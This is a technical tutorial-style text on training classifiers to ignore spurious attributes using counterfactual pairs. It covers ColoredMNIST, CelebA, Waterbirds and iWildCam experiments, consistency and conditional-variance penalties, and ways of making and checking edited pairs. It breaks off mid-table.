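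**Content alone must determine the label.** In ColoredMNIST, the content is the digit's shape. Some labels are flipped, and the colour follows the flipped labels, so it carries information about the label that the shape lacks. In the toy version, the label is $+1$ for 94% of the red digits with shape $+1$, but only 35% of the green ones. A model with the lowest source loss must output these two probabilities. A recoloured pair requires the two outputs to be equal. No model can do both, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any model trained on this data.

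The losses in the toy version show how large the conflict is:

| Predictor | Loss in training | Loss at test | Disagreement on recoloured pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training loss, using shape and colour | 0.35 | 1.38 | 100% |
| Best use of shape alone | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% |
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

In Waterbirds-100, unlike in ColoredMNIST, the bird determines the label without noise. A rule based on the bird fits the training images as well as one based on the background, so a model can satisfy the pairs with little or no increase in training loss. In ColoredMNIST, a model has to accept a higher training loss to satisfy them.

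### The best predictor among the invariant ones

The conflict disappears if we stop looking for the predictor with the lowest source loss overall. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{inv}}$ be the set of counterfactually invariant predictors, and choose

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{inv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Invariance now restricts the search, and training selects the invariant predictor with the lowest source loss. In the toy ColoredMNIST, the rule that always outputs 50% is invariant but has a loss of 0.69, so training selects the rule that uses shape, which has a loss of 0.56.

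Veitch and colleagues prove that this $f^*$ is also the best invariant predictor on the target if the causal relationships and the frequency of each label are the same in both distributions. Only the spurious association between attribute and label may change. These conditions are enough if the label causes the input. In that case, the part of the input that the attribute doesn't affect has the same relationship to the label in both distributions, meaning that each of its values has the same probability given the label. Since the label frequencies are also the same, Bayes' rule implies that the best prediction from that part is the same too. If the input causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions, including that the parts of the input the attribute does affect add nothing to the prediction once the attribute is known.

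This conclusion is weaker than that of Gao and colleagues' theorem, because the best invariant predictor need not be the best predictor on the target. In the ColoredMNIST test set, colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, so a rule that predicts the opposite of the label colour suggests would be 90% accurate, compared with 75% for the shape rule. But this colour rule would be only 15% accurate on the training images, and nothing in those images indicates that the association will reverse. Veitch and colleagues show that $f^*$, which here relies on shape, has the lowest worst-case loss over all the targets their conditions allow, provided that the association is purely spurious and every value of the attribute occurs with more than one label.

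Meeting the requirement lowers accuracy on data like the training data, as in the toy model, where it fell by ten percentage points. Bai and colleagues accept the same trade-off for their method. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments on review helpfulness, sentiment matched the label 30% of the time in training, so an ordinary model could use the mismatch to predict the label. Its accuracy was worse than chance on a test set where sentiment and label matched 80% of the time. Models trained with the appropriate penalty were somewhat less accurate on the training distribution but more accurate when the association changed. These models were not trained on pairs, so the results support the general strategy of restricting the search, not any particular way of training on pairs.

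### Held-out pairs as a test

Since perfect invariance is out of reach, a developer needs to know how far a trained model falls short of it. One way is to keep $m$ pairs out of training and measure the disagreement rate on them:

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\big].$$

The formula contains no labels, so the test works on inputs for which nobody knows the correct answer.

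Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, built such a test for the blond-hair task on CelebA. They used an image editor to change sex-related features such as facial hair and jawline in 720 portraits, and kept the 230 pairs that passed a check by five people. Five other people judged that the editor had changed the perceived sex correctly in 96.5% of these pairs and, on average, had preserved hair colour and smiling in 96.0%.

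They also measured disagreement on a second set of portraits, in which they edited hair length instead. Finally, they measured a gap between the sexes, defined as the largest difference between men and women in how often the model gives a particular answer to people with the same true hair colour.

| Training | Accuracy | Disagreement, sex edited | Disagreement, hair length edited | Gap between the sexes |
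|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| With a penalty on disagreement in pairs that vary sex | 94.1% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| With that penalty and the ordinary model as a teacher | 93.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The penalty removed three-quarters of the disagreements over sex, as intended, but the model became more sensitive to hair length, and the gap between men and women widened. Jung and colleagues attribute this to another shortcut. Hair length correlates with sex in these portraits, but their edits change only facial features, so a model that can no longer use jawlines and beards tends to rely more on hair. Using the ordinary model as a teacher reduced this effect. The new model had to match, on both members of each pair, the average of the teacher's internal features for the two, and the teacher happened to rely less on hair length.

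The widening gap is consistent with the theory of Veitch and colleagues. Their theory implies that an invariant predictor should pass a comparison of groups within each label, but it assumes that the parts of the input the attribute doesn't affect are also statistically unrelated to it, at least within each label. They name this restriction as the main limitation of their work, and hair length violates it. A model can therefore pass the test on individual pairs and fail the comparison between groups, whereas the exclusive-or classifier does the reverse.

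A low disagreement rate is evidence about new pairs made in the same way as the held-out ones, and the evidence is stronger when there are more held-out pairs. Even if a model gave the same prediction for both portraits in all 230 pairs, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1.3% at the 95% confidence level. Jung and colleagues made their training pairs with the same editor and instructions as the held-out pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to ignore traces of that editor. The rate also doesn't count changes that leave the predicted class the same, such as a fall in the probability of blond hair from 99% to 51%.

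A model that always gives the same answer passes an invariance test, so it makes sense to report accuracy next to the disagreement rate, or to add edits that change the label. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses edits that turn a harmful example into a harmless one. It reports how often the two predictions differ and how often both are correct. The difference between these rates is the share of pairs on which the model labels the harmful example harmless and the harmless one harmful.

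Developers can also test more than two versions of each input. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) for classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They used an image generator to produce 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. They then computed how often the diagnosis changed across the versions, how much the predicted probability varied, and the highest loss on any version. Only the loss requires disease labels.

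To test whether the generated versions helped detect bias, they deliberately biased some classifiers. They added a constant to one classifier's score for every female patient. The loss on the original X-rays barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.443, so it would not have exposed the bias, but the average loss over the generated versions rose from 0.594 to 0.771. On average over repeated runs, the ordinary loss rose in 6.3 of nine steps of increasing bias, and the loss on the generated versions rose in 8.7.

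The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested classifiers on X-rays from a different dataset, the classifier with no added bias changed its diagnosis on 14.3% of the generated versions, compared with 15.8% for the classifier with the strongest sex bias in its training data. Some of the changes in that 14.3% may result from real reliance on age or sex, and some may come from the generator, which could alter signs of disease when it changes a patient's age. They advise developers to validate the generator separately and to keep testing on real X-rays from other sources.

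## How pairs are made from domain knowledge

To make a pair, a developer first has to know which attribute should not matter, and an expert can often identify it. A pathologist knows that the hospital's scanner doesn't affect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and an ecologist knows that an animal's species doesn't depend on which camera photographed it.

In other cases, researchers identify the irrelevant attribute from a model's errors. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, describe classifiers that seemed to recognise a person's gender from the iris of the eye. The classifiers were less accurate on photographs of people without make-up, because they had mostly learned to detect mascara. Researchers had extracted the iris from each photograph, but the extracted images still contained bits of eyelash, which mascara thickens.

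An audit can also show that a model relies on an irrelevant attribute before anyone knows which one. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to detect glasses, using 289 photographs of only ten people. They then measured the variance of its output across photographs of the same person with the same label. For people not in the training data, this variance was 18.9, compared with 0.7 for a network trained to keep it small. The ordinary network was apparently using something that changes from one photograph to the next, such as the lighting. A network can also lower this variance by shrinking all its outputs, so they also compared it with the variance between people.

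### Changing the pixels directly

The most precise way to make a pair is to change the attribute with a formula. For ColoredMNIST, Surner and colleagues swap an image's colour channels, which turns a red 7 into a green 7 without changing its shape.

Pairs can be made from tissue images in a similar way, because stain colour varies between hospitals. In *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching*, Gao and colleagues copied each Camelyon training image and randomly shifted the copy's stain colour. Accuracy on images from a new hospital was 65.2% after ordinary training, 90.5% when they added the copies to the training data, and 93.5% when they also trained on the pairing. Most of the gain came from showing the network more colours. With generic random distortions instead, accuracy was 84.3% without the pairing and 89.0% with it, so using knowledge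 of the stain helped in both cases.

Developers can also simulate how a different machine would have recorded the same patient. Gao and colleagues mention work by Ouyang and colleagues that makes pairs of medical images this way. For example, a developer might lower the contrast and add noise to imitate an older scanner. The simulation covers only the differences that the developer thought of. A strong enough change could also hide a faint lesion, leaving the correct answer for the copy unclear.

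### Cutting out the object and pasting it elsewhere

Developers can't change a background with a formula, so they cut out the object along its outline and paste it onto another scene. The wildlife photographs in iWildCam suit this method because outlines of the animals already exist and many frames contain no animal. Gao and colleagues pasted each animal into an empty frame from another location that had the same habitat and where the same species had been seen. This varies the camera site but preserves the habitat, which is useful evidence about the species.

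NICO, a collection of images of animals and vehicles in various settings, has no photographs of empty backgrounds. Gao and colleagues made some by blacking out the object in existing photographs, then pasted a different object on top. Outlining each object took about three seconds with GrabCut, an interactive segmentation tool, and they outlined objects in only 20 images per class. One risk is that the black patch keeps the shape of the removed object, so a cow may be pasted over a patch shaped like an aeroplane.

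They also tested how much the quality of the outline matters, using ImageNet-9 images and copies with a black background. Ordinary training gave a score of 83.3% on test images with random backgrounds.

| How they cut out the object | Copies added to the training data | Copies paired with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle around the object | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| FCN, an automatic segmentation network | 83.9% | 86.6% |
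| GrabCut | 86.0% | 88.1% |

Pairing works best with the most accurate outlines. A rectangle keeps some of the original background, so the network can still use it. The FCN outlines were the least useful when the copies were just extra training images, but they were more useful than rectangles when the copies were paired, possibly because a badly cut object is a poor example of its class but can still train the network not to rely on the background.

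### Repeated records of one person or specimen

Some pairs need no editing because the data already contain several records of the same thing. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen group photographs that show the same person and have the same label, then penalise differences in the model's output within each group. Pose, lighting and clothing vary between the photographs, so nobody has to list them in advance.

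One experiment trained a model to tell men from women in photographs. Most men in the training set wore glasses and most women did not. Of the 16,982 training photographs, 500 counted as grouped. The error rate fell from 38.5% to 24.1% on a test set where only the women wore glasses, but rose from 2.0% to 5.9% on photographs that followed the training pattern.

The benefit depended on grouping photographs by person. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grouped them by label instead, with all the men together and all the women together, the penalty did not reduce errors on the reversed test set. The balance of men and women among the grouped photographs also mattered. When all the grouped photographs showed men, the error rate on the reversed test set was 35.7% with the penalty and 49.4% without it. Both rates are higher than before, so part of the problem was the training data rather than the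 pairing.

The drawback of repeated records is that the developer does not control what varies. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen showed this by compressing the training photographs of people with glasses more heavily than the others, a barely visible difference. An ordinary network had an error rate of 2% when this association held and 65% when they reversed it. Grouping photographs of the same person reduced the 65% to 28%, even though the method had no information that compression was the problem.

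They then replaced these groups with pairs made by compressing one photograph to two different levels. These worked better because the two images differed only in quality. However, making them required knowing that compression was the problem, and repeated photographs are most useful when nobody knows that.

### Matching across sources

When data from several hospitals or cameras contains no repeated subjects, researchers can still match similar ones. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) trains a network to learn features by contrastive learning, then pairs images from different sources that have the same label and similar features.

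The test of the matches used digits and pictures of clothing rotated to different angles, with each angle serving as a source. The correct partner of an image is the same image at another angle. For about half the images, the correct partner was among the ten closest candidates. With three training angles, accuracy on the clothing was 43.8%, compared with 38.4% for random partners of the same class. Accuracy was generally between that of random matching and that of perfect matching.

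If the features used by a matcher like this include the background, it will tend to pair images with similar backgrounds, and those pairs won't teach a classifier to ignore the background.

### Rewriting text

The simplest way to make text pairs is to swap words from a list, such as "he" and "she". *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) cites several projects that used gendered-word swaps to reduce bias in language models. Lists take little work to make and are easy to inspect, but the swaps ignore context. "Her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him", and changing "he" to "she" in a note about prostate cancer produces a very unlikely patient. The swaps also leave indirect clues to gender unchanged, such as the name of a boys' school.

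A language model can handle the grammar and the indirect clues. For example, a developer could ask it to make a product review sound negative while keeping every fact. But the model may also drop a detail, shorten the text or correct the spelling. If it rewrites only one member of each pair, its style becomes another difference between the two.

### Editors that guess the likeliest context

Even a fluent rewrite can miss some of the versions that invariance requires. Mouli and colleagues show this with a task from the previous section, predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. The reviewer's sentiment is the nuisance attribute. They suppose that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and that half of each kind like the product. The tone of the review then depends on both facts:

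| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive tone | negative tone |
| Sarcastic | neutral tone | positive tone |

Suppose an editor receives a positive review and has to write a version with the opposite sentiment. A straightforward fan wrote it with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and a sarcastic critic with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The editor assumes the more likely author, the fan, and writes a negative review. But if a sarcastic critic wrote the original, the opposite version is neutral. Full invariance requires the same output for the positive, negative and neutral reviews, but the editor's pair includes only the positive and negative ones. A model trained on such pairs could still treat the neutral review differently.

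Mouli and colleagues use the term "context-guessing machine" for any person, program or trained model that edits inputs this way. They prove that the invariance these edits impose is never stronger than full counterfactual invariance and is sometimes weaker.

In this example, though, the problem arises only if the developer edits just a few reviews or the editor takes a neutral tone at face value, as a person might. In the table, a neutral review can only come from a sarcastic fan, so an editor that knows the table will write a positive version. That edit links neutral to positive, and together with the first edit it covers all three tones. Neutral reviews make up 5% of the data, so a large random sample would include some.

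A different limitation of the proof's example is that full invariance permits only a constant output, so closing the gap would leave the model unable to distinguish between inputs. The argument shows that an editor's guesses can leave gaps in invariance, but not how often those gaps harm a useful classifier.

The proposed remedy is to consider several possible contexts instead of only the most likely one. A developer can sample contexts in proportion to their probability given the text, or use all the likely ones. For example, the developer could tell the editor to assume that the reviewer is sarcastic and dislikes the product, then ask how the same person would have written if they had liked it. Each original then needs several edits instead of one.

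### Editing portraits with written instructions

Portraits are harder to edit this way, because a person's gender can't be outlined in the image or changed with a formula. Surner and colleagues used FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that edits images from written instructions. For the blond-hair task on CelebA, each edit had to change the person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour the same.

They first sampled 1,300 training portraits from each of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. For blond men, that is nearly all of the 1,387 available. They then generated three candidate edits of each portrait, or 15,600 in total. For a dark-haired man, they asked for a female version that kept his distinctive features, especially hair colour, age and position, in a photorealistic style with natural lighting. For a blond woman, they asked for a male version "with clearly blond hair", since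 a general request to preserve the colour might not have been enough.

Surner and colleagues then discarded edits that changed the hair colour, failed to change the gender, or noticeably altered the accessories, skin tone or head pose. They trained on up to 1,208 of the remaining pairs, equal to 0.7% of the training images.

The pairs they kept still had two faults. The first is entanglement, where changing one attribute tends to change another. For example, a realistic edit from woman to man often shortens the hair. The pair can still be valid, but with less hair visible, its colour may be harder to judge. If an edit from man to woman removes a dark beard, it also removes a clue to hair colour.

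The second fault is that one portrait in each pair is a photograph and the other is generated. They differ in gender and in any traces the editor leaves, such as smoother skin, so training the model to treat them alike corrects partly for those traces. Surner and colleagues consider the quality of the pairs the main limit on their CelebA results, which are worse than those of several other methods, and they recommend careful curation for attributes this entangled.

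Their evidence that imperfect pairs still help is the ColoredMNIST comparison described earlier, in which closely matched digits, and even random images of the same digit, worked far better than ordinary training. The greyscale network that chose the close matches stood in for an expert who can match digits regardless of colour. For both looser kinds of pair, they gave the correction more weight relative to ordinary training.

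The comparison shows that a model can learn from rough pairs, but the digits are only a partial guide to portraits. Differences in handwriting vary from pair to pair, so they may largely cancel out over many pairs. An editor's traces could be much the same in every pair, in which case adding more pairs would not average them out. Also, unless Surner and colleagues required the colours to differ, many of the random pairs matched in colour and so contained no information about it. In the toy ColoredMNIST, 67.5% of digits with a given shape have the same colour, so two drawn at random share a colour 56% of the time.

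### Editors trained on confounded data

An editing model's training data can contain the same correlation that the pairs are meant to break. If nearly all the blond people in an editor's training images are women, the editor may learn to darken the hair when asked to "make this person a man". That would explain why some of the FLUX edits changed the hair colour, although Surner and colleagues did not test for the cause.

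Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, propose a way to measure the problem. They consider attributes that do not cause one another but may share a common cause, called a confounder. For two such attributes $A$ and $B$, their measure of confounding comes to twice the mutual information:

$$2\,I(A;B) = 2\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

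The measure is zero if knowing one attribute reveals nothing about the other. For two attributes with two equally common values each, it is 1.43 bits if they match 95% of the time and 2 bits if they always match.

Their remedy is to train the editor on images that differ in only one of the correlated attributes. Suppose that most 7s in a dataset are red. The method collects the red 7s and the few 7s in other colours, so that colour is the main systematic difference between the two sets. It then trains one network to turn the other 7s red and another to do the reverse. Two more networks, trained beforehand and kept fixed, compare each edit with its original. One raises the loss if the colour has stayed the same, and the other raises it if the digit has changed. The trained editor can then recolour other digits, for example by turning a green 3 red.

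Reddy and colleagues tested this on digits whose identity, colour and background colour matched in 95% of the training images. On test images without these correlations, a classifier scored 43.3% after ordinary training. Adding images from a standard generator trained on the same data lowered this to 30.7%, while adding their edited images raised it to 92.4%. The drop with the standard generator suggests that poorly made synthetic data can be worse than none. Some of the gain from the edited images may instead come from a term they added to the classifier's training, which pulls together the outputs for images of the same class.

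On CelebA, using 10,000 generated images of blond men raised accuracy on real blond men from 70.6% to 79.6%. The edits that produced these images changed hair colour and kept gender. Because hair colour is the label in this task, they don't create invariance pairs. To make invariance pairs, a developer would have to change gender and keep hair colour.

The method needs labels for both attributes and some exceptions to the correlation. If every 7 in a dataset is red, there are no 7s in other colors to learn from. A large general-purpose editor has been trained on images from elsewhere, which may include the missing combination, but a developer usually can't inspect that training data and has to judge the editor by its edits.

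### Checking the pairs

The most important check is whether both members of a pair still have the same correct answer. People can label the two members separately, without knowing which is the original, and the developer can discard pairs whose labels differ. This may remove a large share of the pairs. Jung and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their edited portraits after checking them.

A classifier can automate this check, but the model that needs correcting is unsuitable. If it associates men with dark hair, it may label a correctly edited blond man as dark-haired, and the filter would then remove exactly the pairs that expose the fault. A separate model is safer, provided it doesn't share the same bias. People can test for this bias by reviewing a sample of the pairs it rejects.

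Next, the developer should check what else the edit changed. Annotators can record other attributes before and after, such as hair length, glasses, skin tone and pose. Random changes are less worrying than consistent ones, such as glasses disappearing whenever the edit turns a man into a woman. The developer can also apply Reddy and colleagues' measure to the originals and edits together to see whether gender and hair colour are still correlated.

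Some extra changes are acceptable. For a hair-colour classifier, edits that vary the hairstyle as well as the face could help prevent the shift towards hair length that Jung and colleagues found, as long as the colour stays clear. An extra change needs fixing if it affects the content, or if the model should be allowed to use the attribute that changed.

Finally, both members of a pair should look equally synthetic. One way to test this is to train a small classifier to tell originals from edits, then measure its accuracy on new pairs. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no consistent trace of the editor.

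If it does find one, its size matters. Suppose that changing a man into a woman shifts the model's internal features by $d$, that the reverse change shifts them by $-d$, and that the editor's traces add $s$ in both cases. The average shifts for the two kinds of edit are then

$$m_1 = d + s, \qquad m_2 = -d + s,$$

so $s = (m_1 + m_2)/2$ and $d = (m_1 - m_2)/2$. Real effects won't add this neatly, but if $s$ turns out to be about as large as $d$, a good part of the training signal concerns the editor and not gender. The calculation requires edits in both directions, which is a good reason to make them.

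The usual fix is to process both members of a pair the same way. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen did this by drawing both compression levels from the same distribution. With an image editor, a developer could also run the original through the editor with an instruction that leaves gender unchanged, then pair the two outputs. Waterbirds already has this property because every image is a bird pasted onto a background, which may be one reason pairs work so well there.

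Pairs with obvious artefacts can still be useful. The black backgrounds in the ImageNet-9 copies look nothing like a photograph, yet pairing the copies with the originals raised accuracy by almost five points. Because the black background was the same for every class, it gave the network no new clue to the label. An artefact that appears mainly in one class would be riskier, which is a good reason to run the test for editing traces separately for each class.

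## Penalising disagreement within pairs

Once a developer has a set of pairs, the simplest way to train on them is to add a consistency penalty to the loss. This term grows with the difference between the model's outputs on the two members of each pair. With $n$ labelled examples, $N$ pairs and a measure of disagreement $r$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_j, y_j) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_\theta(x_i, x_i').$$

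The left-hand sum is the task loss from ordinary training. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and larger values increase agreement within pairs but reduce the fit to the labels.

The basic form of the penalty doesn't require the correct answer for a pair. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where most training inputs have no label. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2014 paper by Bachman and colleagues.

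### From a constraint to a penalty

The robustness theorem in *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* assumes that the model gives both members of every pair the same output. For a finite set of pairs, this becomes a constrained problem. Writing $L(\theta)$ for the task loss, we want to solve

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x_i) = f_\theta(x_i') \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

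Suppose $r$ is never negative and is zero only when the two outputs are equal. Then all $N$ constraints hold exactly when the average disagreement $\bar r(\theta)$ is zero, so a single condition can replace them. We can relax this condition to $\bar r(\theta) \le \varepsilon$ for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The method of Lagrange multipliers then minimises $L(\theta) + \lambda(\bar r(\theta) - \varepsilon)$ for a suitable $\lambda$. Since $\lambda\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the parameters, we can drop it, which leaves the penalised objective.

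A smaller tolerance corresponds to a larger $\lambda$, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit we recover the original constraint. The correspondence is exact for a linear model with squared error but looser for a neural network, where training may stop at any of many local minima.

Some tolerance for disagreement is useful because real pairs are imperfect. Yang and colleagues recommend strict equality when an edit leaves the label probabilities unchanged, and a finite $\lambda$ when it may have changed them slightly.

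### The toy model with a penalty

In the toy ColoredMNIST, a digit and its recoloured copy have the same shape and opposite colours, so they differ by $(0, 2)$. The linear model's outputs differ by $2w_c$, and the squared difference is $4w_c^2$. This value is the same for every pair, so one pair has the same effect as a thousand. Adding $4\lambda w_c^2$ to the squared error changes only the equation for colour:

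$$w_s + 0.35\,w_c = 0.5, \qquad 0.35\,w_s + (1 + 4\lambda)\,w_c = 0.7.$$

The solution is

$$w_c = \frac{0.525}{0.8775 + 4\lambda}, \qquad w_s = 0.5 - 0.35\,w_c.$$

| $\lambda$ | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Squared error at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 85% | 10% | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 85% | 10% | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 75% | 75% | 1.20 |
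| 1 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 75% | 75% | 0.90 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |

The weights change gradually with $\lambda$, but the accuracy jumps at $\lambda = 0.135$, where both weights equal 0.37. The predicted class always follows colour when $\lambda$ is below 0.135 and shape when it is above.

At $\lambda = 0.25$, recolouring a digit never changes its predicted class, so the disagreement rate is already zero. But the model still uses colour. Its outputs for the two colourings differ by 0.56, and its squared error at test is worse than the 1.00 of a rule that outputs zero for every image. No finite $\lambda$ reduces the colour weight to zero.

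The table also shows why $\lambda$ is hard to choose. A developer who compares accuracy on held-out images with the training colours will prefer a $\lambda$ below 0.135, because accuracy drops ten points above it. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest taking the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't raise the validation loss considerably. That works better here, because the squared error on training data rises only from 0.44 to 0.48 by the time the model switches to shape. But the developer still has to decide how large a rise is acceptable.

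Many researchers avoid this decision by choosing $\lambda$ on data that resembles the shift. Bai and colleagues, for example, used validation data with group labels on Waterbirds and with different colour correlations on ColoredMNIST. Tuning the penalty may therefore require some group annotations, even though training on pairs does not.

### Penalising variance within groups

The squared difference extends naturally to groups of more than two, such as all the photographs of one person with the same label. Let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be the groups, $n_j$ the number of inputs in group $j$ and $\mu_j$ the model's average output for them. The conditional variance penalty, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proposed in 2017, is

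$$\hat C_\theta = \frac{V_1 + \dots + V_m}{m}, \qquad \text{where } V_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in S_j}\big(f_\theta(x) - \mu_j\big)^2.$$

This penalty estimates how much the output varies among photographs of the same person with the same label. In a group of two, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs, so if every group is a pair, a weight of 1 on this penalty has the same effect as $\lambda = 0.25$ in the toy model. Photographs without a partner add nothing to the penalty.

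On Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's small glasses dataset, the conditional variance penalty lowered the ratio of within-group to between-group variance, so it did more than shrink all the outputs. A standard penalty on the size of the parameters reduced both variances but did not lower the ratio. The conditional variance penalty also reduced the error rate on new people from 18.1% to 15.1%.

**Shifts of any size.** Their main theorem compares ordinary and penalised training when the nuisance attributes can shift arbitrarily far. It assumes that an image has the form

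$$x = k(x_{\text{core}}) + W x_{\text{style}},$$

where the core features depend only on the label and the person, and $x_{\text{style}}$ is a list of $q$ nuisance attributes. The classifier is a logistic regression with weights $\theta$, so its score is $\theta^\top x$. If the nuisance attributes shift by $\delta$, the score changes by $\theta^\top W\delta$.

If $\theta^\top W$ is nonzero, some shift pushes the score in the wrong direction, and making that shift larger raises the loss without limit. Ordinary training gives a nonzero $\theta^\top W$ with probability one, so its worst-case loss is infinite. An unlimited penalty forces the outputs within each group to be equal. Since the members of a group share their core features, $\theta^\top W$ times the difference in their nuisance attributes must then be zero. If these differences span all $q$ directions, then $\theta^\top W = 0$ and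 no shift can affect the output. As the training data grows, the worst-case loss approaches the lowest that any classifier unaffected by these shifts can achieve.

This argument needs three conditions besides the form of the image:

- Within each group, the nuisance attributes can vary in every direction.
- No combination of nuisance attributes cancels out in the image ($W$ has full rank).
- There are at least as many grouped observations as nuisance attributes, counting only the additional members of each group.

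The additive form is probably the least realistic assumption. Pasting a bird onto a lake hides the part of the lake inside the bird's outline, so the lake isn't added to the bird's pixels.

**Small shifts.** For a finite $\lambda$, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use a variant that penalises the standard deviation of the loss within groups. They measure the squared size $\xi$ of a shift relative to the variation within groups. To a first approximation, the worst loss over all shifts up to that size equals the training loss plus $\sqrt{\xi}$ times the penalty. The appropriate weight is therefore $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$, which doubles if the expected shifts are twice as large. The approximation holds only when both the shifts and the variation within groups are small.

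One experiment tested the penalty on 20,000 stick-figure drawings of children and adults. Height was the content and movement was the nuisance attribute. Most of the children were drawn in motion, and most of the adults were standing still. An ordinary network had an error rate of 3% on new drawings of this kind, but 41% on drawings where the adults moved and the children didn't. With just 50 pairs showing the same figure in slightly different poses, the penalty lowered the error rate on the reversed drawings to 9% and raised it on the original kind to 4%.

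The error on familiar images probably rose so little because height alone predicts age well. In their experiment with compressed photographs, where the content is harder to detect, grouping by person raised this error from 2% to 13%.

### What to match

A classifier has several layers at which we can compare the members of a pair. Its last layer multiplies each internal feature $\phi_u(x)$ by a weight $w_{uk}$ and adds the results to get a score for class $k$, called the logit:

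$$z_k(x) = \sum_u \phi_u(x)\,w_{uk}.$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. In the table, a prime marks the value for the second member of the pair, $y$ is the labelled class, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ and $p'$.

| What the penalty matches | Disagreement for one pair |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | $\mathrm{KL}(p, p') = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k / p'_k)$ |
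| Probabilities, by Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence | $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p, \bar p) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p', \bar p)$ |
| All logits | $\sum_k (z_k - z'_k)^2$ |
| All features | $\sum_u (\phi_u - \phi'_u)^2$ |
| The labelled class's logit | $(z_y - z'_y)^2$ |
| Each feature's contribution to that logit | $\sum_u (\phi_u w_{uy} - \phi'_u w_{uy})^2$ |

**Probabilities.** Matching the predicted probabilities is the most direct way to encourage equal predictions. KL divergence depends on which member of the pair comes first and has no upper limit, whereas JS divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$. Both are small when the model confidently predicts the same class for both members, even if the logits differ widely. For example, if a two-class model gives a photograph the logits 2 and −2 and its copy the logits 4 and −4, the probabilities of the favoured class are 98.2% and 99.97%,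 the KL divergence is 0.05 and the JS divergence is 0.006.

**Logits.** The squared difference between the logits in that example is 8, so matching logits continues to reduce the model's use of a nuisance attribute after the probabilities have almost converged. This is useful if the attribute might later have a stronger effect, but the penalty competes more with the task loss.

Feature matching also penalises differences in features that the classifier doesn't use, which makes sense if other classifiers will reuse them. A related method for language models matches internal activations on a request with and without an irrelevant cue. One weakness of feature matching is that a network can reduce the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing its logits, by dividing every feature by ten and multiplying every final weight by ten.

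Matching probabilities, all logits or all features makes sense only if both inputs contain the same evidence for every class, as a digit and its recoloured copy do. It doesn't suit a pair made up of a photograph of a giraffe and a zebra and a cut-out of the giraffe alone, because only the evidence for "giraffe" should stay the same.

For one-class pairs, Gao and colleagues propose matching only the labelled class's logit, or only its probability. But changes in the features can cancel out in the logit. Suppose a giraffe's coat contributes 3 to the giraffe logit and the grass in the background contributes 1. In the copy, the coat still contributes 3, and trees in the background contribute 1. The logit is 4 both times, so the penalty is zero even though the model uses the background in both images.

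**Contributions to that logit.** Logit Attribution Matching, the method that Gao and colleagues recommend, compares the contributions one by one. In the giraffe example, the contribution from grass falls by 1 and the contribution from trees rises by 1, so the penalty is 2. We can also write it as

$$\sum_u (\phi_u - \phi'_u)^2\, w_{uy}^2.$$

A feature adds to this penalty only if it changes within the pair and the classifier gives it weight. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving weight away from features that change, or by making the heavily weighted features more stable. Shrinking the features and increasing their weights by the same factor doesn't lower the penalty, because their product stays the same.

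### Extra data and pairing

Making pairs also produces new images, which a developer could add to the training set with the original labels. To find out what pairing contributes, we have to compare it with that simpler method. Gao and colleagues did so with a ResNet-50 on the iWildCam wildlife photographs, measuring macro F1 out of 100 on cameras absent from training. They used two kinds of copies: generic ones, made by random distortions, and targeted ones, which show the animal at another location.

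| Training | Generic copies | Targeted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no copies | 30.2 | 30.2 |
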